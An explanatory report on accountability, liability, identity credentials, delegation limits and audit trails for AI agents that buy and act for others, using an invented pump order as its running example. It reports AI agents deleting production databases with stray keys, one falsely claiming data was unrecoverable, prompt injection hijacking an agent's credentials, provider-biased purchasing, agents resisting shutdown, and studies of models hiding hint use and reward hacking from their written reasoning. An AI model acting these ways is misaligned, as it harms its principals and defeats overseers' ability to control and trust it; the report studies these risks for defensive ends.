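# Accountability and liability for autonomous AI agents acting for others across networks

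## Agents, principals and the two kinds of network

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as sending messages, calling other online services, filling in forms and making payments. An ordinary chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop. The model reads a web page, an inbox or a database and picks the next step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks again. People and companies now use agents to search for goods, negotiate prices, buy, pay and change records, and the other party often uses an agent too.

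When one of these errands goes wrong, someone has to answer for it and someone has to bear the loss. Merchants and courts have dealt with this problem for centuries when the go-between is human, but they have little experience with software that decides for itself whom to contact and what to accept. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, only in January 2025. It orders groceries and books flights by clicking and typing in a web browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls its release a watershed.

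*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents, which states that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent". The framework instead relies on common features: some independence in planning and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. That is probably good enough for questions of responsibility, where what matters is whether the software can commit someone to something before a person has looked at it.

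Agents still do very little of the world's buying. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping days a year earlier, so the agents' share was roughly one dollar in 2,000. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology", and it is growing steeply from that low base. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026) gives a live count from merchants that use Forter's fraud-prevention service. Agent orders there were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, and they averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases. The Stripe and Forter data come from consumer shopping and leave out most of what firms buy from one another.

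### The parties to a dealing

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The provider builds the agent, or the model inside it, and supplies it to others. The deployer puts the agent into use. A firm that runs its own purchasing agent is both deployer and principal, but when a travel site offers its customers a booking agent, the site is the deployer and the customer whose holiday the agent books is the principal. An agent may also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which can be a new copy of itself or a service that another company runs. Even AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary agent, could create further agents to help it. The counterparty is the person or organisation the principal is dealing with.

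One company can hold several of these roles at once. Kolt raises the case of a customer's agent haggling over a price with a seller's agent when the same company built and operates both. Roles can also shift during a transaction. A sub-agent that begins by collecting prices for one side may end up passing offers between the two sides, and then it is no longer obvious whose sub-agent it is.

Accountability and liability are also distinct. Accountability is the ability to establish who is answerable for an action and to make them explain and correct it. Liability is a legal duty to perform a contract or compensate for harm. The two words are near synonyms in everyday speech, and in a well-run case the same party is both accountable and liable.

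Suppose, though, that a hotel's agent books a guest for the wrong night. The hotel traces the error through its logs to the manager who set the agent up. She explains the error, changes the setting and finds the guest the right room. She has answered for the mistake, but the guest has lost nothing and nobody owes any money. Suppose also that a storage company runs dozens of agents, and one deletes a customer's files. A court orders the company to pay because the software was the company's. But the company kept no logs, so the fault remains, and nobody can find out which agent deleted the files, on whose instructions, or whether it will happen again.

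Kolt treats accountability and liability as separate aims that call for separate tools. Visibility into what agents do helps hold the right people accountable, and liability rules spread the cost of harm among those who design, operate and use the agents. The two aims still depend on each other, because a claimant usually has to prove what caused the loss, which can be impossible without records.

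### What changes when the agent is software

Much of this vocabulary comes from the law of agency, the rules about people who act for other people. The standard American summary of those rules, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), says that "at present" a computer program is not an agent but an instrument of whoever uses it. Scholars dispute this. Either way, there are some large practical differences between human agents and software agents.

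The most obvious difference between a human agent and a software agent is that software owns nothing. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells a human agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The agent spends $150. If the overspend falls outside the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50 difference. A software agent has no money and cannot be sued, so the principal, the provider, the deployer or the counterparty must bear the loss.

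The usual ways of keeping an agent honest also depend on the agent having something to lose. Principals tie pay to results, and the law threatens fines, the loss of a licence or prison. Kolt argues that none of this carries over easily, because AI agents do not by default value money or freedom. A developer could perhaps train an agent to care about its own funds, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency tries to suppress, since the agent would then have a reason to enrich itself at its principal's expense. Such training might also fail to address the cause of the harm. In Kolt's view, AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, by mishandling situations unlike any in their training, and commissions or fines will not make them more competent.

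A corporation does not feel a fine either, but fines still influence corporations because the people who run them care about money and reputation. Penalties can influence providers and deployers in the same way, since they have assets and reputations to protect and can retrain, restrict or withdraw an agent. The difficulty of punishing software is therefore mostly a reason to penalize the people and companies around it, which only works if someone can identify them.

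Software is also easy to copy and delete. When a firm dismisses a dishonest buyer, it is rid of that buyer, and a bad reference may follow the buyer to the next job. But when an agent is deleted, its operator can start an identical one a second later under another name. Copies also share any flaw in the original, and one trained system may be acting for millions of principals on the same day. Kolt notes that switching an agent off can be expensive where important work depends on it, and that some agents may be able to resist being switched off.

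Speed also makes agents hard to supervise. An agent can make more decisions in a minute than a supervisor can read in a day, and a firm that has an employee approve every step loses most of the benefit of using the agent. Researchers are working on using a second agent to monitor the first, but Kolt points out that the monitor is open to the same failures, and that monitoring alone neither prevents nor penalises anything. However, developers can build an agent to record everything it does, automatically and in detail, which is an advantage over a human employee.

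The last difference, loyalty, is harder to see from outside. A human agent owes loyalty to the principal, but an AI agent runs on a provider's model, often on the provider's computers, and the provider has its own business interests. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's price limit, and the user never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

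That case is hypothetical, but the commercial pressure is real. Meta's assistant Muse is free to use, and Landymore reports that Meta is counting on transaction fees from the purchases it makes to offset the cost of running it. These fees do not show that Muse favours any seller, but they give Meta an interest in a purchase going through even when the user would be better off buying nothing.

### Closed and open networks

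How much these differences matter depends on where the agent acts. An agent that places orders on a stock exchange deals with firms that had to apply for membership, while an agent on the public web may meet anyone. The two kinds of network differ in who admits members, who knows their identity, who keeps the records, and who pays for losses.

| | Stock exchange | A company's internal network | Public web |
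|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits members? | The exchange, under rules that a public regulator oversees | The company | No one; anyone with a connection can join |
| Who knows their identity? | The exchange knows its member firms; brokers must identify their customers | The company, which issues the accounts | Often no one; a site knows what its visitors reveal |
| Who keeps the records? | The exchange and its members, because the law requires it | The company, to whatever standard it sets | Each site keeps its own, if any; there is no common record |
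| Who pays for losses? | The member firm behind the order; if it fails, the clearing house | The company, at least at first | Whoever suffers them, unless a contract, a payment scheme or a court shifts the loss |

A closed, regulated network is one whose operator admits identified members under rules that a public authority enforces. A clear example is a financial exchange, where a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees each trade. The clearing house holds deposits from its members so that if one firm fails, its trading partner does not bear the loss. An open network, such as the public web, is one that anyone may join without an operator's approval. A company's internal network is closed, since the company knows everyone on it, but it is not regulated in this sense because the company writes and enforces the rules itself.

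An exchange establishes whose agent is trading before the first order goes in. If a trading program malfunctions, every order it sends carries the name of a member firm, and that firm has money available to meet claims. On the web, a seller's agent may come with little more than an address, and whoever runs it may be in another country or out of business by the time a complaint arrives. But an open network lets a buyer find a new supplier and deal with it the same day. Closed networks are safer partly because they keep people out, including many who would have been good trading partners.

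Many real settings mix the two kinds of network. An online marketplace may check its sellers and let anyone browse. An unknown shop's website is open like any other, but a card payment made there passes through a card scheme. The scheme's member banks know the shop and the cardholder, and its rules determine who bears the loss in a dispute. An agent may begin inside a company's network, find a seller on the open web and pay through a bank, which may have its own restrictions on outside agents. The four questions then have different answers at different stages of one purchase.

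### An order for 200 pumps

Suppose a firm runs a purchasing agent supplied by a software company. The firm instructs the agent to buy 200 returnable pumps, built for a specified mains voltage, for at most $40,000 in total. The agent hires a sub-agent to gather quotes, then negotiates with a seller's agent. The two agents agree on 200 pumps at $190 each, or $38,000 in total, but the pumps are non-returnable and built for the wrong voltage.

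The firm here is the principal and deployer, the software company is the provider, and the seller is the counterparty. The agent stayed $2,000 under the price limit but did not follow the instruction. The instruction was not vague, since the firm had specified both the voltage and the right of return. A payment system that checked only the amount would have let the order through. This makes the pumps a more awkward case than one Riedl and Desai cite, in which a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, because a spending cap would have stopped the egg purchase.

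These facts have several possible explanations. The sub-agent may have dropped the voltage from the quotes it passed back. The firm's agent may have seen the voltage but given more weight to the price. The seller's agent may have described the pumps wrongly, or the provider may have had an arrangement with the seller. Each explanation puts the fault with a different party, and the firm, which has received pumps it cannot plug in, has no way to tell which is correct.

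This purchase raises several questions. Could the seller's agent have used digital credentials and a signed mandate to check whom it was dealing with and what the firm had authorised? Does any record show where the voltage requirement was dropped, and who holds that record? Had anyone independent tested either of the firm's two agents before the firm relied on them? Did the messages between buyer and seller have fields for voltage and return terms, and when did the exchange of offers become a deal? Does that deal bind the firm, which had asked for something else? If so, can the firm recover any of the $38,000 from the provider or from whoever runs the sub-agent? How many of these answers would change if the firm had bought its pumps on a network where every member was known and had put down a deposit?

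## Identifying an agent and limiting what it may do

When the firm's purchasing agent first contacts the pump seller, the seller receives only a message from an unfamiliar address. Before shipping $38,000 of pumps, the seller needs to know that a real firm is behind the message and that the firm has allowed this software to spend its money. Engineers call the first check authentication and the second authorisation. Both are needed because an agent can prove which firm it belongs to without having permission to buy on that firm's behalf.

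### Which thing to identify

"The agent" can mean the model, a running copy of it or, loosely, the person or firm it works for. A seller learns little from knowing the model, because many other agents share it. A running copy is a single process with its own instructions and memory, and it may exist for less than a minute. Sellers care most about the identity of the person or firm, who has the money.

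*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented example to show how hard it can be to identify the agent responsible for an action. A user lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI visits the user because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist. The agent that approved the connection left a name and a build number, but nobody claims it.

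The authors distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal. "Thick" identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. They compare thin identity to the Know Your Customer rules, which require banks to establish who is behind an account. Establishing who is behind an agent is harder, because starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company. People also have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace even when they have done nothing wrong, since any link back to them could lead to a lawsuit.

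Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because the principal may be abroad, dead or broke, and even a careful principal cannot foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. They want the law to be able to penalise the agent directly, as it can penalise an employee as well as the employer, which requires finding the right target. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what her twin Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy so long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one deters neither. They conclude that penalties have to follow how the agents' goals are structured, however many copies or models are involved.

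This argument depends on agents changing their behaviour when the consequences change. The authors think capable agents will, because they already adjust to costs and obstacles while pursuing a task. Kolt expects much of the harm to come from incompetence, which weakens the argument, and the pump order looks more like a case of incompetence. Thick identity would also do little to help a seller get paid. Thin identity seems more urgent for ordinary commerce, and engineers already have most of the components it needs.

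A traceable identity lets a counterparty check whom it is dealing with, lets an investigator attribute an action afterwards, and lets someone step in when an agent malfunctions. Each use needs a different level of detail. The seller needs the firm's name. An investigator needs to know whether the purchasing agent or its sub-agent dropped the voltage. Whoever steps in has to find the running copy and, if the fault lies in the model, every other copy. A useful identifier therefore links the principal, the copy and the model.

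### Credentials inside an organisation

A credential is a digital proof of identity or permission that a recipient can check. Most credentials rely on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message.

If the pump firm runs its purchasing agent on its own servers, it could identify the agent with SPIFFE, a standard for giving identities to running programs. When the agent starts, a SPIFFE service inspects the machine and the process and compares them with the programs the firm has registered. If they match, the service issues a signed certificate containing the agent's name within the firm. The agent presents this certificate when it connects to a system such as the stock database, and the database software checks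 the signature and expiry time. Certificates are short-lived and renew automatically, so to shut the agent out, the firm removes the agent's registration and lets the last certificate expire.

The certificate establishes which program is calling. For what the program may do, firms commonly use OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets one program use an account held elsewhere without learning the password:

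1. **Issuing.** The agent asks the firm's authorisation server for access to the ordering system. An employee signs in and approves, and the server issues an access token, a short piece of data that specifies the permissions, the service it is meant for and the time it expires.
2. **Presenting.** The agent attaches the token to each request it sends to the ordering system.
3. **Checking.** The ordering system confirms that the token is genuine and current, and refuses any request outside its permissions.
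4. **Revoking.** The firm tells the server to issue no more tokens. A token already in use may go on working until it expires, unless the ordering system asks the server about every request.

The last step is the reason engineers prefer tokens that last minutes to tokens that last months.

SPIFFE and OAuth work well here because one organisation runs both ends. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE verifies the identity of the machine or container that is running, not the model. If a provider replaces the model, the certificate stays valid even though the agent may behave quite differently.

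### Credentials between strangers

The pump seller has no access to the firm's authorisation server and no reason to trust it. Two standards aim to solve this problem on open networks. A decentralised identifier is one that its owner creates from a public key, without asking a registrar. It points to a document that lists the owner's public keys and the addresses where others can reach the owner. A verifiable credential is a claim about the identifier's owner, signed by an issuer. The holder stores the credential, and the verifier checks it against a registry of public keys and cancelled credentials, often kept on a blockchain.

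For the pumps, the firm's bank could issue a credential that confirms the firm's legal name and ties it to the firm's public key. The firm would then sign a second credential stating that its agent's key may buy pumps on the firm's behalf until 5 p.m. on Friday. The seller's software sends the agent a new random number, and the agent signs it and returns it with both credentials. Because the number is new, the signature shows that the agent has the private key and that nobody is replaying an old message. The seller's software then looks up the public keys, verifies that the firm signed the agent's credential and the bank signed the firm's, and checks the expiry times and the list of cancelled credentials. To withdraw the agent's authority, the firm adds the second credential to that list, and the change takes effect for each seller when its software next checks the list.

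This chain ends at the bank, so a seller who has never heard of the bank learns very little from it. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar suits agents badly, because operators can copy and retire them at machine speed across platforms that do not trust one another. They may be right about identifiers, but someone the seller trusts still has to vouch for the firm. Without such an issuer, a decentralised identifier shows only that today's visitor holds the same key as yesterday's, and a new identifier costs almost nothing to create.

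Some identity checks on the open web identify only an agent's provider. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs the web requests it sends, so a site can confirm that a request came from OpenAI's service. The site cannot use the signature to determine which user the agent is acting for.

A key also does not establish who is operating the agent or what code it is running, as Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID*. In their example, one agent buys a laptop from another. Someone could take over the buyer's agent or replace its program with a malicious one, and the key would still produce valid signatures. Their prototype has the owner pass a biometric check and registers the link between owner and agent on a blockchain. The agent then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it is running the program its owner registered. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation ran as stated,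 without revealing its private inputs. To detect swapped models, Ramil and colleagues instead propose comparing an agent's measured behaviour over time with what the registered model should do.

Both proposals would make it harder to pass off one program as another. They would help less with honest mistakes, because a registered program run by its rightful owner can still order pumps for the wrong voltage.

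### Why holding a key proves so little

Many agents use simpler credentials. They carry an API key, a long string of characters that gives access to a service's programming interface, or a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. A cloakroom ticket works the same way, since the attendant gives the coat to whoever presents the ticket and cannot tell whether that person found it on the floor.

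*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why API keys and long-lived bearer tokens are riskier with agents. An API key typically gives broad access to a service and proves nothing about the caller. A long-lived bearer token can carry some limits, but anyone who copies it can use it. Agents carry these credentials across networks and tools, and organisations often leave them in plain text in configuration files, notes and logs, the kinds of files that agents read while they work.

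Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is a standard that ties a token to a private key. The agent creates a key pair and sends the public key to the authorisation server, which records a fingerprint of it in the token. With every request, the agent sends the token and a proof signed with its private key. The proof contains the address it is calling, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint and that the proof is fresh. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce a new proof without the private key, and a copied proof does not work for a different request.

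DPoP does not help if the thief also obtains the private key or controls the agent that holds it. An attacker can sometimes take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, which is called prompt injection. The agent then signs the attacker's request with its own key, and the request passes every check. DPoP is still a large improvement, since stolen tokens have caused many serious breaches. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

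### Passing on less authority than you have

The sub-agent that gathers quotes for the pumps needs some authority of its own. The safe rule is attenuation, which means that each party in a delegation chain may pass on no more authority than it received.

Stated formally, suppose an agent has a set of permissions P, an expiry time T and a budget B. It creates n sub-agents and gives sub-agent i the permissions Pᵢ, the expiry time Tᵢ and the budget Bᵢ. Attenuation requires that

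- Pᵢ ⊆ P for every sub-agent (its permissions are a subset of its parent's);
- Tᵢ ≤ T for every sub-agent (its authority ends no later than its parent's);
- B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ ≤ B (the budgets handed out add up to no more than the parent's).

Whatever the parent spends directly must also come out of B. The same rule applies at every step, so an agent ten steps down the chain cannot have a permission that the principal never gave to the first agent.

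Say the firm lets its agent search, request quotes, place deposits and buy, for up to $40,000, until 5 p.m. on Friday. At 10 a.m. on Thursday, the agent gives a sub-agent permission to request quotes and place deposits of up to $500 in total for one hour. This is allowed because the agent has both permissions itself, the sub-agent's permissions expire before the agent's do, and the $500 comes out of the agent's budget, leaving $39,500 for the pumps. If the agent created the same sub-agent at 4:30 p.m. on Friday, it would have to cut the hour to 30 minutes. It could create 80 sub-agents with $500 each, but that would leave no money for the pumps.

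A seller can check the permissions and the expiry time by comparing the sub-agent's credential with the one it came from. The budget is harder to check because the sub-agent could offer a $500 deposit to three sellers within the same minute, and each would see a valid credential for $500 but not the $1,500 total. Someone has to keep a running total, such as a payment company that handles all the deposits or an authorisation server that approves each one. An exchange or a company network can require everyone to use such a service. On the open web, the firm has to arrange one itself.

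Attenuation caps the damage a sub-agent can do but does not improve its work. A sub-agent that passes back quotes with the voltage missing is still within its permissions. The most it could lose directly was $500, but the other agent was authorized to spend the $38,000 and did so.

Ordinary OAuth permissions are often too crude to express limits like these, because they are fixed labels such as "payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces them with a structured description. The sub-agent's request could specify the type of action (a deposit), the highest amount ($500), the currency and the sellers it may pay. The authorisation server approves or narrows these details and attaches them to the token. The extension defines the format but leaves most of the fields for its users to define, so the firm and its suppliers would have to agree on a field for mains voltage before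 they could use one.

Transaction Tokens, another specification still in development, cover what happens after a request arrives. A purchase may pass through a dozen services inside a company, and a service near the end may see only the one just before it. A token service at the entrance issues a short-lived signed token that records who made the request and what it was for. Each service passes the token along and can refuse any request that does not match it. NIST mentions the scheme as a way to keep narrowing authority as agents delegate. The scheme only covers services within one zone of trust, typically a single company. When a sub-agent belongs to another company, the two companies need a separate agreement about whose tokens to accept.

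### Signed mandates for payments

Online payment systems generally assume that a person clicked "buy". Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant for purchases where an agent does the buying, and it replaces the click with mandates, signed records of what the principal has authorised. The first version, which Google published in September 2025, had three kinds. The intent mandate records what the buyer wants before the agent goes shopping. For the pumps, its main fields would look like this:

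| Field | What it records | The pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The buyer's wishes in ordinary language, written by the agent and confirmed by the buyer | 200 pumps for the specified mains voltage, at most $40,000 in total |
| Cart confirmation | Whether the buyer must approve the final cart | No |
| Merchants | Which sellers the agent may use | Any |
| Product codes | Which exact products it may buy | Any |
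| Refundability | Whether the goods must be refundable | Yes |
| Expiry | When the authority ends | Friday, 5 p.m. |

The seller creates the cart mandate and signs it so that the price cannot change afterwards. It contains a cart identifier, the seller's name, the items and prices, the total and an expiry time. The payment mandate is for the banks and card networks. It identifies the payment and the cart it belongs to, and contains the total, the payment method, the seller's agent, the time and the buyer's authorisation. That authorisation is a signature over digital fingerprints of the cart and the payment details, so nobody can attach it to a different purchase.

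These records make part of the pump dispute easy to resolve. Refundability has its own field, so a program could have compared it with the seller's terms and stopped the order. The voltage is in the description, so a program would have to interpret a sentence to check it, and the original mistake may have happened at that same step.

A mandate proves that a certain key signed certain words and that nobody has changed them since, but it cannot prove that the agent read the instruction correctly. If the agent leaves the voltage out of the description and a busy employee confirms it, the firm has signed an instruction it never meant to give. If the description is right but the cart contains a product code for the wrong pump, both signatures are valid, and anyone who looks up the code can see the mismatch. The firm can then show that the error occurred between its instruction and the cart, but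 it will need other records to find out which agent made it.

A valid signature also does not prove that the person behind it had the right to give the order. A junior buyer with a $5,000 limit might have access to a key that can sign for $40,000. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue more generally that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the legal authority it acted under.

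### How these limits fail in practice

The easiest way to give an agent access is to give it your password, and NIST reports that this has quickly become common. The agent then looks exactly like the user. If it orders the wrong pumps through an employee's account, the supplier's records show that the employee ordered them, and the employee can plausibly deny it. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under her account creates a similar problem, because it can reach everything she can. A token that names both the employee and the agent would avoid this, as would a separate, restricted environment for the agent on the laptop.

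Companies can require such measures from their staff, but a shop or a bank cannot require them from its customers, and may struggle to tell an agent from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to give agents their own means of logging in, linked to the user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. NIST believes the secure option will also have to be the easy one, which seems right given how long people have ignored advice about sharing passwords.

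Keys that grant too much access do more sudden damage. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. By the founder's account, the agent was working on another problem when it found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume. Someone had created the key to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. NIST warns more generally that agents try several routes to a goal, and that even a tightly restricted agent may come across a forgotten credential that lets it do more.

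An earlier case shows how little a written instruction helps. Arbel and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an explicit instruction to make no changes. It then falsely claimed that the data was unrecoverable. The instruction was only more text for the model to process. If the assistant's credential had not allowed deletions, the database would have rejected the command regardless of how the model interpreted the instruction.

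Agents that create further agents make credentials harder to manage at every step, from issuing to revoking. A system may start and discard hundreds of short-lived copies in an afternoon, so setting up a permanent credential for each is impractical. If they all use the parent's key, the service at the other end cannot tell them apart, and any copy can do whatever the parent can. Giving each copy its own short-lived credential solves this but makes it harder to stop them all at once. If a firm cancels its purchasing agent's authority at 10:20, a seller who checks only the sub-agent's credential may keep accepting it until it expires at 11:00. Unless the seller checks the whole chain of credentials, the firm is exposed for up to 40 minutes.

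People stop reading approval requests when there are too many of them, so human approval may not make up for weak automatic limits. NIST compares this to an attack on logins in which a criminal with a stolen password sends the owner repeated approval prompts until the owner taps "yes" to make them stop. Too many requests from an agent lead its user to do the same, even with no criminal involved. The record will show that a human approved each step, but it is weak evidence of oversight if the user clicked "allow" without reading the requests.

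The prompts can also create risk. Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent's software ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. This helps when the instruction was unclear, but the same feature could be used to ask for a password, and the protocol's documentation warns against using it for sensitive information. Some AI companies are instead working on "flight plans", where the user approves a series of actions once, before the agent starts. A plan can't cover everything the agent will run into. For the pumps, the most useful single approval would probably come at the end, with the cart's voltage and return terms shown next to the original instruction. An employee could have checked them in a minute, with a good chance of catching both errors.

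### NIST's identity and authorisation project

Most of these parts exist, but there is no agreed way to assemble them for agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds and documents example systems from commercial products, is working on this. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), was open for comment from February 5 to April 2. The paper proposes starting from existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and finishing with a practice guide based on a working example.

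Much of the paper consists of basic questions. How can a firm give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need? How does an agent prove that it has authority for a specific action? Should its identity be fixed, or last only as long as the task?

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session. A separate NIST inquiry into agent security produced similar requests. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare, the OpenID Foundation and others as wanting unique verifiable credentials for agents, narrow permissions, and revocation at machine speed. The respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

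Progress since then has been modest. NIST followed its August post with a second in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI) records that by mid-November the NCCoE had also released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. It was still taking comments on a rolling basis, and the demonstration was still only planned. In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government itself had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

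The project's scope limits it more than its pace does. Booth and colleagues confine the first effort to agents inside organisations, where the owner can see and control both the agents and the systems they use, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage. A finished guide from the first effort would help the pump firm keep its purchasing agent within bounds, but it would not help the seller decide whether to believe a message from a stranger's agent.

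## Keeping records that trace an action to a person

A seller checks an agent's credentials before shipping anything. If the wrong pumps arrive, the firm needs an audit trail, which is a set of time-ordered records that let someone reconstruct an action and its authorisation. That person may be an auditor, insurer or judge who did not witness the events and has no reason to believe either side.

### What the records must contain

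For each step, an outsider needs to know who called whom, what the task was, which authorisation the caller used, when the step happened and how it ended. Firms can easily overlook two further fields. One is the model version, which matters because the provider may have replaced the model by the time anyone complains. The other is a parent identifier, the number of the entry that led to this one. Without it, a firm with 40 agents has thousands of entries sorted by time and no way to tell which quote led to which order.

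Here is one possible log for the pumps, assuming that the firm needed 230 volts:

| Entry (parent) | Thursday | Caller → recipient | Task | Authorisation | Caller's model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 9:50 | Purchasing manager → purchasing agent | Buy 200 returnable 230-volt pumps for at most $40,000 | Manager's buying limit | None | Accepted |
| 2 (1) | 10:00 | Purchasing agent → sub-agent | Get quotes for 200 returnable 230-volt pumps | Firm's mandate | A, version 4.1 | Accepted |
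| 3 (2) | 10:12 | Sub-agent → seller's agent | Quote for 200 pumps | Permission to request quotes | B, version 2.0 | Offer: $195 each, 120 volts, no returns |
| 4 (3) | 10:15 | Sub-agent → purchasing agent | Report the best quote | Permission to request quotes | B, version 2.0 | "200 pumps at $195 each" |
| 5 (4) | 10:24 | Purchasing agent → seller's agent | Negotiate and order | Firm's mandate | A, version 4.1 | 200 pumps at $190 each, $38,000 in total |

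An investigator would start at the order and follow the parent numbers back. Neither the order nor the report in entry 4 mentions a voltage. In entry 3, the seller's agent correctly described its pumps as 120-volt and non-returnable, but the sub-agent had asked only for "200 pumps". Entry 2 contains the full instruction, so the voltage was lost between entries 2 and 3. The sub-agent could have caught the mistake when it read the offer, but it left the voltage and the return terms out of its report. The purchasing agent then ordered from a quote that lacked both, although its own instruction required them.

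Only entry 1 leads to a person. If the chain stopped at entry 2, the firm would know which program sent the request but not who had asked for the pumps. In NIST's concept paper on agent identity, Booth and colleagues treat this link as unsolved and ask how to bind an agent's actions back to human authorisation and how to make its logs tamper-proof.

### Making records hard to alter

Engineers have good tools for detecting changes to a log. Most start with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, while changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint. A hash chain includes each fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

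h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

H is the hash function and || means "followed by". For the first three pump entries, with a starting value of 0000 and invented four-character fingerprints (real ones commonly have 64 characters), the chain might be:

- h_1 = H(0000 || entry 1) = a41f
- h_2 = H(a41f || entry 2) = 7c02
- h_3 = H(7c02 || entry 3) = e95b

Suppose the purchasing agent had left the voltage out of entry 2. After the pumps arrive, someone at the firm adds "230-volt" to that entry to shift blame to the company that runs the sub-agent. The altered entry gives 19d8 instead of 7c02, so h_3 is no longer e95b. Anyone who has the original e95b can detect the change.

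But the firm could recalculate the whole chain in a fraction of a second. Signing each fingerprint with a private key stops an intruder who lacks the key, but not the firm, which holds it. The firm therefore needs to send e95b to someone it does not control. An independent timestamping service can sign the fingerprint together with the current time without ever seeing the entries. The firm can still rewrite anything it has recorded since the last timestamp, so if it sends one fingerprint a day, it has up to a day to alter entries undetected.

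None of this guarantees that an entry is true. If the sub-agent had recorded that it asked for 230-volt pumps when it had not, the chain would preserve the false entry. An action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. A dishonest firm could also keep two chains, timestamp both, and produce whichever suits it.

A log is more trustworthy if the agent does not write it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected records with separate software that intercepted each model request, response and tool call. Records are even more trustworthy if the counterparty keeps its own copy, since the buyer and the seller rarely want to falsify the same thing.

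### What a model's reasoning can explain

The pump log records what happened and on whose authority, but not why the sub-agent dropped the voltage. A firm can also log the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which reads like an explanation but is often incomplete.

To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers commonly add a hint to an exam question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

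Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 openly downloadable models on 498 questions with misleading hints. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, words related to the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer. This share ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Such words appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. A firm that logs only its agents' messages, and not their reasoning, would therefore miss many signs of what influenced them.

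The hint appeared in these models' reasoning about 88% of the time, far more often than in the earlier experiments. Part of the difference may come from Young's method, which was to search for keywords such as "professor". A professor's opinion can appear in a model's reasoning without any indication that it determined the answer. In related work, Young found that the choice of scoring method can shift such results by up to 30 percentage points, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

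Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task) rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. The problem may also be growing in products, since TNW (2026) reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tries to evade oversight.

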